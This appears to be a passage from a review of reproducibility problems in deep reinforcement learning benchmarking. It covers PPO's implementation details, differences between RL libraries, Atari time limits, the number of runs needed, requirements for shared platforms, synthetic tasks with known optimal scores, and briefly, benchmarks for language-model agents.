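| PPO without additions | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO without additions (the usual baseline) | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| TRPO with additions | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| PPO with additions, without clipping r | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |

The usual comparison is between the first and third rows, where PPO is ahead by 18%, 23% and 38%. When neither algorithm has the additions, PPO is 2% behind on Walker2d and 5% and 15% ahead on the other two robots. When both have them, PPO trails TRPO by 22% on Humanoid and leads by 8% and 2% on the other two. Most of the published improvement therefore came from the additions. The Humanoid result may overstate TRPO's advantage a little, because Engstrom and colleagues tuned the additions for TRPO but kept the Baselines settings for PPO.

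The search for the best settings gave the version without clipping a learning rate five to seven times lower than standard PPO's. Smaller steps also keep the policy from changing too much, so the low learning rate probably made up for some of the missing clipping. The last row is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that PPO hardly needs its clipping formula.

The formula also does not enforce its own limit on r. At the start of each round of updates, the new policy equals the old one, so r is 1 for every action and clipping has no effect on the first step. A large first step can carry r well beyond 1.2, and for a good action the formula then only removes the incentive to raise r further. On Humanoid, the largest ratios stayed above the limit throughout training.

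Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020), in *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, extended the search to more than 50 choices. They wrote one configurable program, checked that it matched the published PPO scores when set up like Baselines, and trained over 250,000 agents on five of Gym's robots. Many choices interact, so they varied related ones together at random. For each option, they reported roughly the score a researcher could expect after trying 20 random combinations of the other choices.

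Making the initial weights in the policy network's last layer 100 times smaller raised performance on Humanoid by 66%, because the agent's first actions then hardly depended on what it observed. This was one of the strongest effects, though papers rarely mention this detail. Rescaling observations was crucial on every robot except Hopper. Clipping the value estimates, as the Baselines code does, lowered scores at every threshold tested.

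Andrychowicz and colleagues also found that PPO's formula beat the alternatives on four of the five robots and was among the best on the fifth. Plain policy-gradient updates, which don't limit how much the policy changes, did worst. This fits the results of Engstrom and colleagues if limiting the change is essential but clipping is only one way to do it.

The studies' findings differ on other details. Andrychowicz and colleagues found that rescaling the advantages made little difference. Rao and colleagues found that PPO learned nothing on some DeepMind Control Suite tasks unless it both rescaled the advantages and lowered the learning rate during training. The value of a detail depends on the task and the rest of the program, so a list of good settings cannot replace a description of what a study ran.

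The most used list of PPO's implementation details is a tutorial, *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (ICLR Blog Track, 2022). Of the 37 details, 13 apply everywhere, nine are for Atari, nine for robot control, five for networks with memory and one for an unusual type of action. OpenAI had reorganised its code several times, and different releases could give different results, so the tutorial also identifies which release to copy.

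### Five libraries with the same settings

These studies changed details inside a single program. Most researchers download a library instead, and *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations* tested whether the choice of library matters.

The researchers first ran a small trial of five DQN implementations on three Atari games. The learning curves differed widely, even with the same hyperparameters. At the start of an episode, before there are four frames to stack, Stable Baselines3 fills the stack with copies of a frame, while Dopamine fills it with zeros. More importantly, Stable Baselines3 starts reducing the share of random actions immediately, while Dopamine does so much later.

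The main experiment used PPO because it needs far less memory than DQN, so a server could run eight agents at a time instead of two. It compared the original implementation in OpenAI Baselines with those in four popular libraries: Stable Baselines3, CleanRL, RLlib (which specialises in training on many machines) and Tianshou. All five used the hyperparameters from the PPO paper, and each was trained five times on each of 56 Atari games, for a total of 1,400 runs. The whole project took about 10,000 GPU hours.

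Half of the PPO runs with Baselines, Stable Baselines3 and CleanRL scored above the human games tester, compared with fewer than 15% of the runs with RLlib and Tianshou. RLlib's or Tianshou's version would have been an easy baseline for a new algorithm to beat.

The three better libraries performed about equally across all 56 games when compared by probability of improvement with bootstrap intervals. The researchers then tested each game separately and found significant differences in nine. The table gives average scores over five runs.

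| Game | Stable Baselines3 | CleanRL | Baselines, as supplied | Baselines, same time limit as the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis | 881,192 | 946,388 | 2,088,141 | 848,218 |
| Double Dunk | −2.7 | −3.4 | −13.4 | −3.0 |
| Tennis | −4.2 | −4.2 | −14.2 | −3.9 |
| Chopper Command | 5,519 | 6,057 | 841 | 914 |
| Gopher | 1,521 | 4,946 | 4,752 | 5,086 |
| Krull | 10,370 | 9,589 | 9,536 | 9,654 |
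| Robotank | 19.8 | 9.5 | 13.9 | 12.7 |
| Video Pinball | 37,963 | 55,678 | 48,812 | 72,581 |
| Zaxxon | 10,241 | 5,548 | 6,025 | 6,686 |

### The time limit on an episode

To find the cause, the researchers read the source code of the three better libraries, removed one difference at a time, and retrained. They found three differences.

The libraries use different functions to limit the size of an update, and Baselines averages its updates over several processes. Neither difference had a visible effect, as the scores still differed after the researchers switched off each feature.

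The third difference was the time limit. Stable Baselines3 and CleanRL ran the games through Gymnasium, which ends an episode after 108,000 frames, or 30 minutes of play. Baselines used the older Gym, whose default limit was higher. When the researchers set the same limit in Baselines, the significant differences disappeared in Atlantis, Double Dunk and Tennis.

In Atlantis the average fell from 2.09 million to 0.85 million. A good player can survive and keep scoring for a long time, so the result depends heavily on when the software stops the game. In Double Dunk and Tennis, scores were lower with the longer limit. The score in both games is the player's points minus the opponent's, so a longer match probably gave the opponent more time to pull ahead of a weak agent.

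The study classes the time limit as an inconsistency between implementations of PPO, but the limit is part of the task, because nothing in PPO determines how long an Atari game may last. The only cause the researchers confirmed by experiment is therefore another case of studies running different tasks under the same name. Here it happened because two libraries relied on the default limits of different environment packages, either of which can be reasonable.

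### The six games without an explanation

Six games still showed significant differences with equal time limits. Stable Baselines3 had the highest score in Krull, Robotank and Zaxxon and the lowest in Gopher and Video Pinball. In the sixth game, Chopper Command, Baselines scored far below the other two.

Some of these differences may be due to chance. With 56 tests at a threshold of 0.05, about three games would appear to differ even if all the programs were identical. The standard correction for so many tests lowers the threshold to about 0.0009. Of the six games, only Chopper Command passes it, with a p-value of about three in a billion. The others have p-values between 0.006 and 0.036, and five runs per library are too few to show which of those differences are real.

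The researchers reported the differences to the libraries' developers. The developers of Stable Baselines3 and CleanRL found two more inconsistencies that might explain the results on the remaining games, one in how the libraries handle time limits and one in how they clip value estimates. The researchers did not test either.

Tianshou's developers traced its low scores to a misleading code example in their repository. The under-15% result therefore measures what a careful user gets by following Tianshou's instructions, and its PPO code may be sound. RLlib's developers had not responded about PPO by publication, so its low scores remain unexplained. They did confirm an inconsistency in their version of SAC. The researchers first noticed it in release 2.2.0, and it was still there in 2.34.0.

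The researchers note that testing only on Atari-5, or on any of the other small subsets proposed with it, would have missed the differences in six of the nine games. A fault that affects only a few games barely changes the median score that those subsets are used to predict.

### An old conclusion with new code

The same researchers then tested whether switching libraries can change a paper's conclusions. They chose the 2017 study by Islam and colleagues, partly because it described its settings unusually well. That study recommended hyperparameters for DDPG on HalfCheetah, using code other than the original DDPG program. The researchers repeated three of its experiments with the Stable Baselines3 version of DDPG, running each setting five times.

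| Hyperparameter | Conclusion in 2017 | Result with Stable Baselines3 |
|---|---|---|
| Shape of the network | Layers of 400 and 300 units beat both smaller networks | Two layers of 100 units did as well |
| Reward scale | No rescaling was best | No clear difference between the three scales |
| Batch size | 128 was best | 128 was best |

In two of the three comparisons, a clear winner in 2017 became a tie. The study describes these outcomes as flipped, which is too strong because neither of the settings that lost in 2017 now won. Five noisy runs on HalfCheetah can also easily produce a tie between settings that really differ. The experiment does show that the 2017 recommendations, which more than 300 papers had cited, are a weak guide for someone who uses another library.

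This also matters for the 23 papers, published between 2017 and 2024, that the researchers had found treating implementations as interchangeable. In one of them, the single-agent and multi-agent versions of a method used different SAC programs and scored almost the same, and a difference that small could come from the programs alone. But the researchers reran only the 2017 study, so the number of papers whose conclusions would change is unknown.

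### Reference code

One remedy is for everyone to use the same few well-maintained programs, such as Stable Baselines3 and CleanRL. Stable Baselines3 offers complete agents, built from parts that several algorithms share, which a researcher can train with a few lines of code. CleanRL instead puts each algorithm in a single file, which makes it easy to read and modify, but its developers have to repeat any correction in every file that needs it.

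*How Stable are Baselines* (Janssens, 2025), a master's thesis at Leiden University, compares both libraries line by line with a third, TorchRL. The table shows how their PPO programs for robot control behave by default.

| Detail | Stable Baselines3 | CleanRL | TorchRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the time limit ends an episode | Adds the estimated value of the next state | Treats it as if the task had ended | Adds the estimated value of the next state |
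| Clipping of value estimates | Off | On | Off |
| Learning rate | Constant | Falls during training | Falls during training |
| Rescaling of observations and rewards | No | Yes, in a wrapper around the environment | No |
| Actions outside the permitted range | Cuts them off at the limit | Cuts them off at the limit | Squeezes them smoothly into the range |

The first two rows are the inconsistencies that the developers had pointed to in the Atari study. CleanRL's handling of the time limit is also the error that Pardo and colleagues described in 2017. CleanRL's developers have left it in place because, in their experience, it doesn't affect scores much. On one robot task, a cart with a double pendulum, CleanRL's PPO beat the other two, and Janssens suspects that this error is the reason.

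Janssens used three libraries to train PPO, SAC and a third algorithm on eight robots, with four sets of hyperparameters and five runs each. When all three libraries used the same settings, the algorithms mostly ranked in the same order in each. When each library used its own defaults, the order arguably changed in half of the comparisons, so "default settings" in a paper means little unless the library is named.

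### Stored runs

Researchers who need a baseline can also reuse someone else's training runs if they can find out exactly how those runs were made. *Open RL Benchmark* (Huang, Gallouédec et al., 2024) presents a public collection of nearly 25,000 runs from a dozen libraries, which took more than eight years of computing time. For each run, the collection includes the full learning curve, internal measurements such as the value network's error, all hyperparameters, the random seed and the exact version of every software package. For CleanRL runs, a tool prints the commands to install those versions, download the code and start the run again.

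Huang and colleagues demonstrate the store by testing a change to a small detail of PPO, the target from which the value network learns. They used the stored Stable Baselines3 runs as the baseline, so they didn't have to train it themselves. They changed only the target calculation in the same code and trained three new runs on each of 15 tasks. The change lowered scores on Atari and made no clear difference on the other tasks.

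The list of package releases matters as much as the scores because it would show a reader that one set of Atari runs used Gym and another used Gymnasium. Anyone looking for the different time limits would have to start with that difference. But the store accepts runs on Gym, Gymnasium and EnvPool, so a researcher still has to check that two sets of runs used the same task before plotting them together.

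### Testing programs against each other

Software engineers often use differential testing, in which they give the same input to two programs that should do the same thing. Any difference in the output points to a mistake in one of them. Because reinforcement learning scores vary between runs, the five-library study treated the hyperparameters as the input and the distribution of scores over many games and runs as the output.

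Its researchers recommend that library developers run such tests automatically whenever they change their code, and Tianshou's developers replied that they already planned to. A full test on 56 games takes a lot of computation. Testing single functions, such as the advantage calculation, takes much less and shows where a fault lies, but it works only where two libraries divide the program into matching parts.

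A difference between two programs doesn't show which is wrong. In Chopper Command, the outlier is Baselines, the original PPO program. The majority may be right, or the newer libraries may share an improvement that the paper never described.

### The risk of a shared mistake

The strictest form of sharing puts both algorithms in one codebase. *SLM Lab* (2019), a library built for such comparisons, implements PPO as about 140 lines added to a simpler algorithm. The two algorithms share all their other code, so any difference in their scores must come from those lines. Engstrom and colleagues used the same principle when they added PPO's extra features to TRPO.

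Comparisons inside the codebase are fair only if its shared parts suit every algorithm equally. To save computing resources, SLM Lab's developers let DQN and SAC store 200,000 past experiences instead of the usual million, and they suspect this is one reason some scores fell short of published ones. PPO doesn't store past experience, so the smaller limit didn't affect it.

A bug in shared code can also go unnoticed, because it affects all the algorithms being compared. Engstrom and colleagues thank Chloe Hsu for finding a bug in their first implementation of PPO and TRPO. Comparing the two algorithms within that code might never have revealed it.

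Comparing separate libraries gives some protection against doubtful implementation choices, but less than the number of libraries suggests. Developers of both Stable Baselines3 and CleanRL helped write the tutorial on the 37 details, which documents the Baselines code, so the three libraries score similarly partly because of copying. Value clipping is a doubtful choice that spread this way. The PPO paper doesn't mention it, but the Baselines code included it and CleanRL still switches it on by default, although Andrychowicz and colleagues found that it lowered scores on Gym's robots. A differential test between Baselines and CleanRL would not detect the problem because both use value clipping.

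## What a shared platform has to fix

A shared codebase keeps algorithms comparable only within that codebase. In the six cases, most of the misleading scores came from studies that different people ran with different software, and the difference that mattered varied from case to case.

| Case | What differed | How it came to light | What it changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant and Hopper | Ant: observation, reward, simulator version. Hopper: body, reward, rule about falls | A user printed Ant's observations; researchers ran the same algorithms on both Hoppers | Ant scores from different simulator releases stopped being comparable; two model-based methods matched SAC on one Hopper and earned nothing on the other |
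| Atari settings | Frame skip, actions, lost lives, randomness, time limit, scoring rule | Researchers compared the rules in published papers and retrained agents under one set | Rainbow's median fell by almost as much as its lead over DQN |
| Traffic signals | Observation, reward, roads, simulator, scoring rule | Researchers ran published methods on the same city roads | Independent DQN agents beat two methods designed for coordination |
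| Reruns of 2017 and 2018 | Hyperparameters, code, number of runs | Researchers retrained the baselines and compared TRPO with itself | TRPO appeared to differ significantly from TRPO |
| Atari 100k | Tuning, scoring rule, number of runs | One group trained each algorithm 100 times per game | CURL's lead over DER reversed, and SPR's lead over DrQ shrank by almost half |
| PPO | Details of the code, time limit | Researchers switched details on and off and compared libraries game by game | Most of PPO's lead over TRPO came from details outside its formula |

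In the first three cases, the fault was mainly in the environment. PPO's lead came from the learning code, and TRPO appeared to differ from itself because there were too few runs. Fixing one of these faults does not fix the others. Running each algorithm 30 times on each Hopper gave precise averages, but the two Hoppers were different tasks. The ten TRPO runs all used the same program on the same task, so better documentation would not have prevented the false difference.

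It can be hard to tell a difference in the environment from a difference in the code. For example, the time limit that separated the PPO libraries looked like a difference in the learning code.

Some faults also take more training to find than others. A user discovered Ant's missing contact forces with a few random actions and no training. Tracing PPO's lead to its additions required training at least 80 agents for each average, and checking the Atari 100k results took 18,200 training runs. A platform should therefore check the environment automatically before anyone runs the large comparisons.

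### A specification and a label for everything that runs

At a minimum, a shared platform needs to specify the task completely, including all nine items from the cart-pole example and every setting that the environment's name leaves open. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (Luo, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 2,000 papers, separates the environment (states, actions and transitions) from the task (reward, starting states, discount factor and horizon). The name Ant-v5 fixes neither, because a user can replace the robot and change every reward weight. The safest approach is for the program to write the settings in use to a file, which researchers publish with their scores.

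Such a file would have shown the two time limits in the PPO comparison before anyone trained an agent. It would also have shown that MPLight's sensors had unlimited range, which Ault and Sharon found only by reading the code. But it would not have revealed Ant's missing forces, because Ant's settings were the same under both releases of MuJoCo.

Version labels therefore have to cover the simulator and the wrappers as well as the environment's own code. The Atari agents held each action for 16 frames because a new emulator default was combined with older training code, although each was correct on its own. The Open RL Benchmark, the public store of training runs, records the exact release of every package to address this problem.

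A list of releases shows that something changed but not whether the change matters. To check this, the platform could store a test episode, with a fixed sequence of actions and the observations and rewards that followed, for each new installation to replay and compare. In Ant, the replay would have returned zeros for all 84 contact-force entries. The comparison would need some tolerance because rounding differences grow quickly in a simulated robot, and a short episode would not reveal a time limit of 108,000 frames.

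A shared platform needs long-term maintenance to keep earlier versions working, and this applies to algorithms and data as well as environments. Huang and colleagues describe researchers who wanted to compare a new version of IMPALA, an algorithm that trains on many machines, with older versions. They had to retrain the baselines because the original developers had not published their raw results and no longer maintained their code. The TF-Agents library had put its learning curves on a website that was closing down.

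### Budgets and held-out tasks

A platform has to fix both the training budget and the tuning budget. On Atari 100k, Rainbow and SimPLe had the same training budget, but Rainbow's settings came from runs ten times as long, so a rule about training length would not have made the comparison fair. Counting all the experience an algorithm uses during tuning would help. If a researcher tries 20 settings with three runs each, tuning uses 20 × 3 × 100,000 = 6 million decisions per game, 60 times the length of one final run. Readers who saw this figure for both the new algorithm and its baseline could judge whether one had an advantage.

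The training budget should suit the question. Castro lists Atari studies that trained for 400,000, 4 million, 40 million, 100 million and 200 million frames, and suspects that the choice mostly reflects computing costs. He gives BBF as a good example, an agent designed for 100,000 decisions but also run for longer to check that it kept improving.

Held-out tasks guard against a different kind of unfairness, in which researchers develop a method on the same tasks later used to evaluate it. MPLight did well on regular grids like those its developers had used but poorly on the streets of Cologne and Ingolstadt. A platform with a few cities reserved for testing would have exposed this weakness earlier. The protection wears off once papers report scores on the reserved tasks, because researchers can then pick the ideas that do well there, as happened with Atari. A platform therefore needs a supply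 of new tasks, or a way to generate them.

### How many runs, and who pays for them

Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, measured how many runs a trustworthy ranking needs. They ran each of eight standard algorithms about 334,000 times on each of 14 small, fast classic environments, roughly 37 million runs in all, and treated the averages as the algorithms' true scores. They then drew simulated studies of 10 to 1,000 runs from this pool and checked whether each study's 95% bootstrap intervals contained the true scores.

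They conclude that researchers should not rely on these intervals with fewer than 100 runs per algorithm and environment. When the environments are weighted so that no algorithm can win through a favourable choice of weights, identifying the best one can take 1,000 runs or more, unless one algorithm is ahead in every environment. The best algorithm was easier to identify with more environments and harder to identify when the algorithms were similar in quality.

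Agarwal and colleagues had found that ten runs per game gave accurate intervals on Atari 100k. The two studies disagree partly because they set different standards. Agarwal and colleagues checked the interval for one algorithm, while Jordan and colleagues counted a simulated study as a failure if any of its eight intervals missed the true score. The stricter standard is right for ranking eight algorithms, but few groups have the computing power to meet it. On Atari 100k, 1,000 runs of a single algorithm on every game would take 9 to 15 years on one processor.

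Faster simulation makes more runs possible. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) presents eight robot tasks with safety limits, each at three difficulty levels, that run entirely on a graphics processor. Training is up to 200 times faster than on comparable benchmarks that simulate on ordinary processors. Testing seven algorithms ten times on every task and level takes 7 × 8 × 3 × 10 = 1,680 runs of 500 million steps each.

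Tomilin and colleagues chose ten runs because their confidence intervals narrowed quickly up to five runs and only slowly after that. But the confidence interval for any average narrows roughly with the square root of the number of runs, so this pattern does not show that ten are enough. With ten runs, one can reliably detect a difference of about 1.3 standard deviations between two algorithms on one task, but many published gains are smaller.

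Making an environment faster often requires rewriting it, which can change the task even if the name stays the same. *Meta-World* is a set of 50 tasks in which a robot arm pushes, picks up and places objects. *Benchmarking Massively Parallelized Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Robotics Tasks* (2025) rebuilt it to run many copies in parallel, replaced the original Sawyer arm with a Franka Emika Panda, and adjusted the rewards so that an agent could solve each task. These changes are reasonable, but scores from the two versions are not comparable.

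Groups can also share the computation. If 20 groups each add five runs of the same baseline to a public store, they all have access to 100 runs, more than any of them could do alone. This works only if all 20 ran the same task with the same code, so it depends on the specification and the labels.

### Stored results and reference code

Raw results also let others correct a mistake without retraining. Agarwal and colleagues had DER's score at every evaluation, so they could rescore it by the rule that CURL's developers had used. A printed learning curve is a poor substitute. Huang and colleagues found that, in influential papers, the shaded band around a curve could mean the standard deviation, half the standard deviation, the full range of the runs or a 95% interval. Some papers did not explain the band or had none.

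Few libraries share complete data. In early 2024, Huang and colleagues singled out Dopamine and Sample Factory as the best at this, while several others published only summaries or pictures of curves. Huang's group also acknowledges that its own data store has weaknesses, because libraries evaluate agents differently and use different names for the same measurement, and because the store keeps no history of changes to its runs.

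Reference code saves researchers from writing a weak baseline by accident, but only if its instructions are right. Tianshou's low PPO scores came from a misleading example, so a platform needs to test its examples as thoroughly as its algorithms. Two implementations by different people are safer than one, but the benefit is smaller when both copy the same detail, as happened with PPO's value clipping.

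### Tasks with a known best score

Most scores in reinforcement learning, like those on Gym's Hopper, are relative because nobody knows the highest possible return. Two proposals from 2026 design tasks around a best policy chosen in advance.

A task designer normally specifies the physics and the cost of each step, and finding the best policy is then too hard except in simple cases. In *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning via Stochastic Converse Optimality* (2026), Ibrahim, Ouerdane and colleagues instead start by choosing the lowest total cost that any policy can achieve from each state, and then solve for physics that make this choice correct.

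Take a task with a single number as its state, the position s, and a single number as its action, a. Each step costs 1.5s² + a², and the discount factor is 0.5. The designer decides that the lowest possible total cost from position s should be 2s². One solution of the equations is

next position = s + a + noise

with the best action a = −s/2. The result is easy to check without the noise. The first step costs 1.5s² + 0.25s² = 1.75s² and moves the position to s/2. From there the remaining cost is 2 × (s/2)² = 0.5s², which discounting reduces to 0.25s². The total is 2s², as the designer intended. Noise adds a constant to the cost and doesn't change the best action.

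Ibrahim and colleagues used the same method to build robot arms with several joints and a vehicle that responds to commands with a delay. They trained five algorithms on these systems, including PPO, SAC, DDPG and TD3, an improved version of DDPG. On the arms, TD3 had the best average when episodes began from varied positions, though its interval overlapped those of SAC and PPO. When the only change was that every episode began from the same position, PPO was clearly best and TD3 came last.

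Comparing the algorithms with the known optimum shows how well they control the arms, which a ranking cannot show. In both experiments, the winner's average cost was about 60 times the lowest possible cost or slightly more, so neither winner had learned to control the arms well.

It does not fix the rest of the protocol. PPO won by a wide margin on the vehicle, but Ibrahim and colleagues disclose that PPO and A2C, a simpler relative of PPO, had much more training experience than the other three algorithms, although elsewhere in the paper they describe the budgets as matched. Their method also requires a particular form of cost and noise, so success on these tasks doesn't guarantee success on messier ones.

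Pleiss, Schmidt and Schiffer (2026), in *Synthetic Monitoring Environments for Reinforcement Learning*, reach a known optimum more directly. They generate a neural network at random and make it the best policy by definition. The agent doesn't see the network, but it earns more reward the closer its action is to the network's. States and actions are lists of numbers between 0 and 1, and in the default version the reward for each step is

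reward = max(0, 1 − 4 × average error)

An agent that misses each number by 0.1 earns 0.6 per step. One that always answers 0.5 has an average error of about 0.25 and earns almost nothing. The best possible return over a 100-step episode is 100.

The user can change one property at a time, such as the observation dimension, the number of action values, the delay before rewards arrive or the complexity of the hidden policy. The two suites' versions of Hopper differ in both the number of joints and the reward, so comparing them can't separate the two effects. With ten runs per setting, Pleiss and colleagues found that PPO coped best with delayed rewards and SAC with large observations and actions. TD3 did very well on small tasks, but its performance declined fastest as the tasks grew.

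The design makes the tasks easier because every state offers the same maximum reward. The action that earns the most now is therefore also the best in the long run, whereas in Atari games an agent often has to accept a loss for a later gain. Pleiss and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks leave out features of real problems, such as sudden changes in dynamics and narrow bottlenecks. These environments are better for finding out why an algorithm fails than for predicting how it will perform elsewhere.

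### Very large task suites

Other researchers try to make results more general by adding tasks. MMBench, which Hansen and colleagues introduced in 2026, combines 200 continuous-control tasks from ten domains, including robot arms, walking robots and arcade games. According to *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), MMBench gives its tasks a fixed episode length and switches off early termination.

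This makes the tasks easier to handle together, but it changes some of them. Switching off early termination alone made MBPO fail on Hopper, so scores on MMBench's versions of the Gym robot tasks are not comparable with scores on Gym's own versions.

Episode lengths need the same care, so that readers don't have to work out why they differ. *Bigger, Regularized, Categorical* (2025) ends Meta-World episodes after 200 steps, while MMBench's task list gives 100. The two would agree if each MMBench decision lasted two simulator steps. That would also explain why the list gives 500 steps for Control Suite tasks, whose usual limit is 1,000.

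Averaging over 200 tasks should also reduce noise, as it does over the Atari games, as long as a separate agent learns each task. If one network learns all 200, an unlucky set of initial weights can affect every score, so researchers still need several full training runs.

*Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) uses a successor, MMBench2, with 210 tasks. The experiments adapt a trained model to ten tasks it was trained on and ten new ones created for this test, so the suite has a held-out set for now.

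### Which platforms meet which requirements

No existing platform meets all ten requirements. The table lists those that come closest on each.

| Requirement | Met by | Met in part by |
|---|---|---|
| Complete task specification | Synthetic monitoring environments | Gymnasium, whose names leave settings open; RESCO, where the user chooses observation and reward |
| Labels that cover simulator and wrappers | Open RL Benchmark, for each stored run | Gymnasium, for its own code |
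| Fixed training and tuning budgets | None | Atari 100k, for training only |
| Held-out tasks | Building2Building, MMBench2 | ALE, though most researchers now tune on the test games |
| Enough runs | Atari 100k, for the algorithms that Agarwal and colleagues retrained | CRAX, with ten runs |
| Stored raw results | Open RL Benchmark, Dopamine | Tianshou, for some tasks |
| Reference code | CRAX, RESCO, LibSignal | Gymnasium, through separate libraries such as CleanRL |
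| Low running cost | CRAX, EnvPool | Atari 100k, at three to five hours per run |
| Known best score | CartPole, synthetic monitoring environments, the tasks of Ibrahim and colleagues | DeepMind Control Suite, where 1,000 is a ceiling that may be out of reach |
| Long-term maintenance | Gymnasium | LibSignal, where one fixed controller's result changed between papers |

The largest gap is control over the tuning budget. A platform can control how long an agent trains, but it cannot track how many settings a researcher tried beforehand. Until a platform runs the tuning itself, it depends on researchers reporting that number honestly.

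Several requirements also conflict. For example, rewriting an environment can reduce the computation it needs, but leaving it alone keeps its specification stable. A shared platform should put the specification and labels first, because pooled runs, stored results and reference code are unreliable without them.

### What a benchmark is for

The requirements make sense only if ranking algorithms is worthwhile, and Jordan and colleagues think researchers rely on it too much. They examined 144 papers with experiments from the 2022 NeurIPS conference. Of these, 131 (91%) compared performance on benchmarks, and 51 (35%) included what they call scientific testing, an experiment designed to show how an algorithm works. They object that benchmarking is costly and that it shows which algorithm did well but not why.

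A small grid of four rooms illustrates the alternative. One goal, ten steps from the start, is worth 5 points, and another, 17 steps away, is worth 10. The experiment compared ways of exploring the grid, such as adding a bonus for rarely tried actions or starting episodes in rarely visited places. It measured both the score and how far each policy was from the best one across the whole grid. Starting in rarely visited places improved the policy in many more positions, a benefit that the score from the usual start does not measure. No method came close to the best policy everywhere, which suggested a further experiment on the learning rate.

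Each algorithm had 100 runs, which take little compute on a small grid. On larger tasks, scientific testing can take as much compute as a benchmark. Engstrom and colleagues' work on PPO's additions, a good example of such testing, required hundreds of trained agents. When even a second run would take too much compute, Jordan and colleagues suggest pausing one agent during training, briefly changing its exploration method, measuring the effect and then restoring the agent.

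Patterson and colleagues distinguish scientific studies from demonstrations. A demonstration shows that something is possible, as when a program learned backgammon in the 1990s. A scientific study tests a claim about an algorithm and controls for other explanations. Both are useful, but confusing them causes problems. An agent that beats the games tester in all 57 Atari games is a demonstration, and one success is enough. Showing that its learning rule is better than another requires repeated runs and matched conditions. Patterson and colleagues compare benchmarks to the mazes scientists use to study learning in rats, where the maze itself is of no interest.

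Voelcker and colleagues define a benchmark as software or data that comes with guidelines for its use and a measure for ranking algorithms. By this definition, a set of environments without a protocol is not a benchmark. They also distinguish benchmarks, which researchers use to gather evidence about a method, from test environments, such as a simulator that an engineer uses to develop a good controller for one particular robot.

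Descriptions such as "legged robot" do not provide that evidence, as the two Hoppers showed. Voelcker and colleagues want researchers to describe tasks by measurable properties. Their example is the "effective horizon", which other researchers proposed in 2023 to measure how hard an Atari game is to explore. If two tasks had similar values on several such measures, researchers would have a reason to expect a result on one to hold on the other. Luo and colleagues complain that researchers often choose environments for popularity rather than suitability.

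Shared benchmarks have helped researchers develop new methods and check published results. Tomilin and colleagues credit the ImageNet contest with encouraging modern image-recognition networks, and the Atari games with supporting the development of DQN. Agarwal and colleagues could correct the published rankings on the Atari 100k benchmark because competing groups had used the same 26 games, training length and summary score. Traffic-signal researchers had no common benchmark for years, so their claims were much harder to check.

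Castro, who would keep benchmarks mainly as a way to understand algorithms, makes six recommendations:

1. State exactly how the software corresponds to the mathematical description of the task.
2. Report the discount factor used in training and the one used in scoring, and keep the second the same for every algorithm.
3. State the training length and explain how it relates to the research question.
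4. Name the tasks used for tuning and for evaluation, preferably with no overlap, and compare algorithms only on the evaluation tasks.
5. Pay less attention to combined scores and more to individual games.
6. Prefer benchmarks that are well understood, varied, extendable and free of the experimenter's bias.

The first four take little effort, and they would have prevented or exposed several of the faults in the six cases. Single-game scores are noisy, so anyone who follows the fifth needs more than the usual five runs.

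The sixth recommendation counts against the synthetic tasks of 2026, since reinforcement learning researchers designed them for reinforcement learning research. Nobody designed Atari games to suit an algorithm, but nobody knows their best policies or can change one property without disturbing others, as researchers can with synthetic tasks. Jordan and colleagues suggest using both kinds of task. Researchers would first learn how an algorithm works in controlled experiments, then check on a benchmark that the idea still works elsewhere. This check supports a weaker claim than a ranking does, so it needs fewer runs.

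### Platforms for language-model agents

Many of the same faults recur in platforms for language-model agents, programs in which a language model chooses actions such as calling a tool or clicking a link. According to *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents* (2026), researchers choose training methods by their results on benchmarks such as ALFWorld, a set of household tasks. Some groups still build their own tasks, as traffic researchers did. For *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), researchers wrote a simulated office because they needed three different replies to the same action, reporting success, failure or nothing. The need was reasonable, but earlier methods have no scores in that office. By contrast, *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) describes a shared set of 1,800 tasks on ten simulated websites, where the same actions always have the same result, though the model's random choice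 of words and changes in a provider's service can still alter a run. *The Synthetic Web* (2026) also fixes the search results, the prompts and the model that grades the answers, Claude Opus 4.1. If the provider withdraws that model, nobody will be able to repeat the grading, much as Ant-v2 now depends on an old release of MuJoCo. The benchmark gives each model ten attempts per condition in each simulated world, which measures how much one trained model's results vary. To compare two training methods, researchers would also have to train several models with each.
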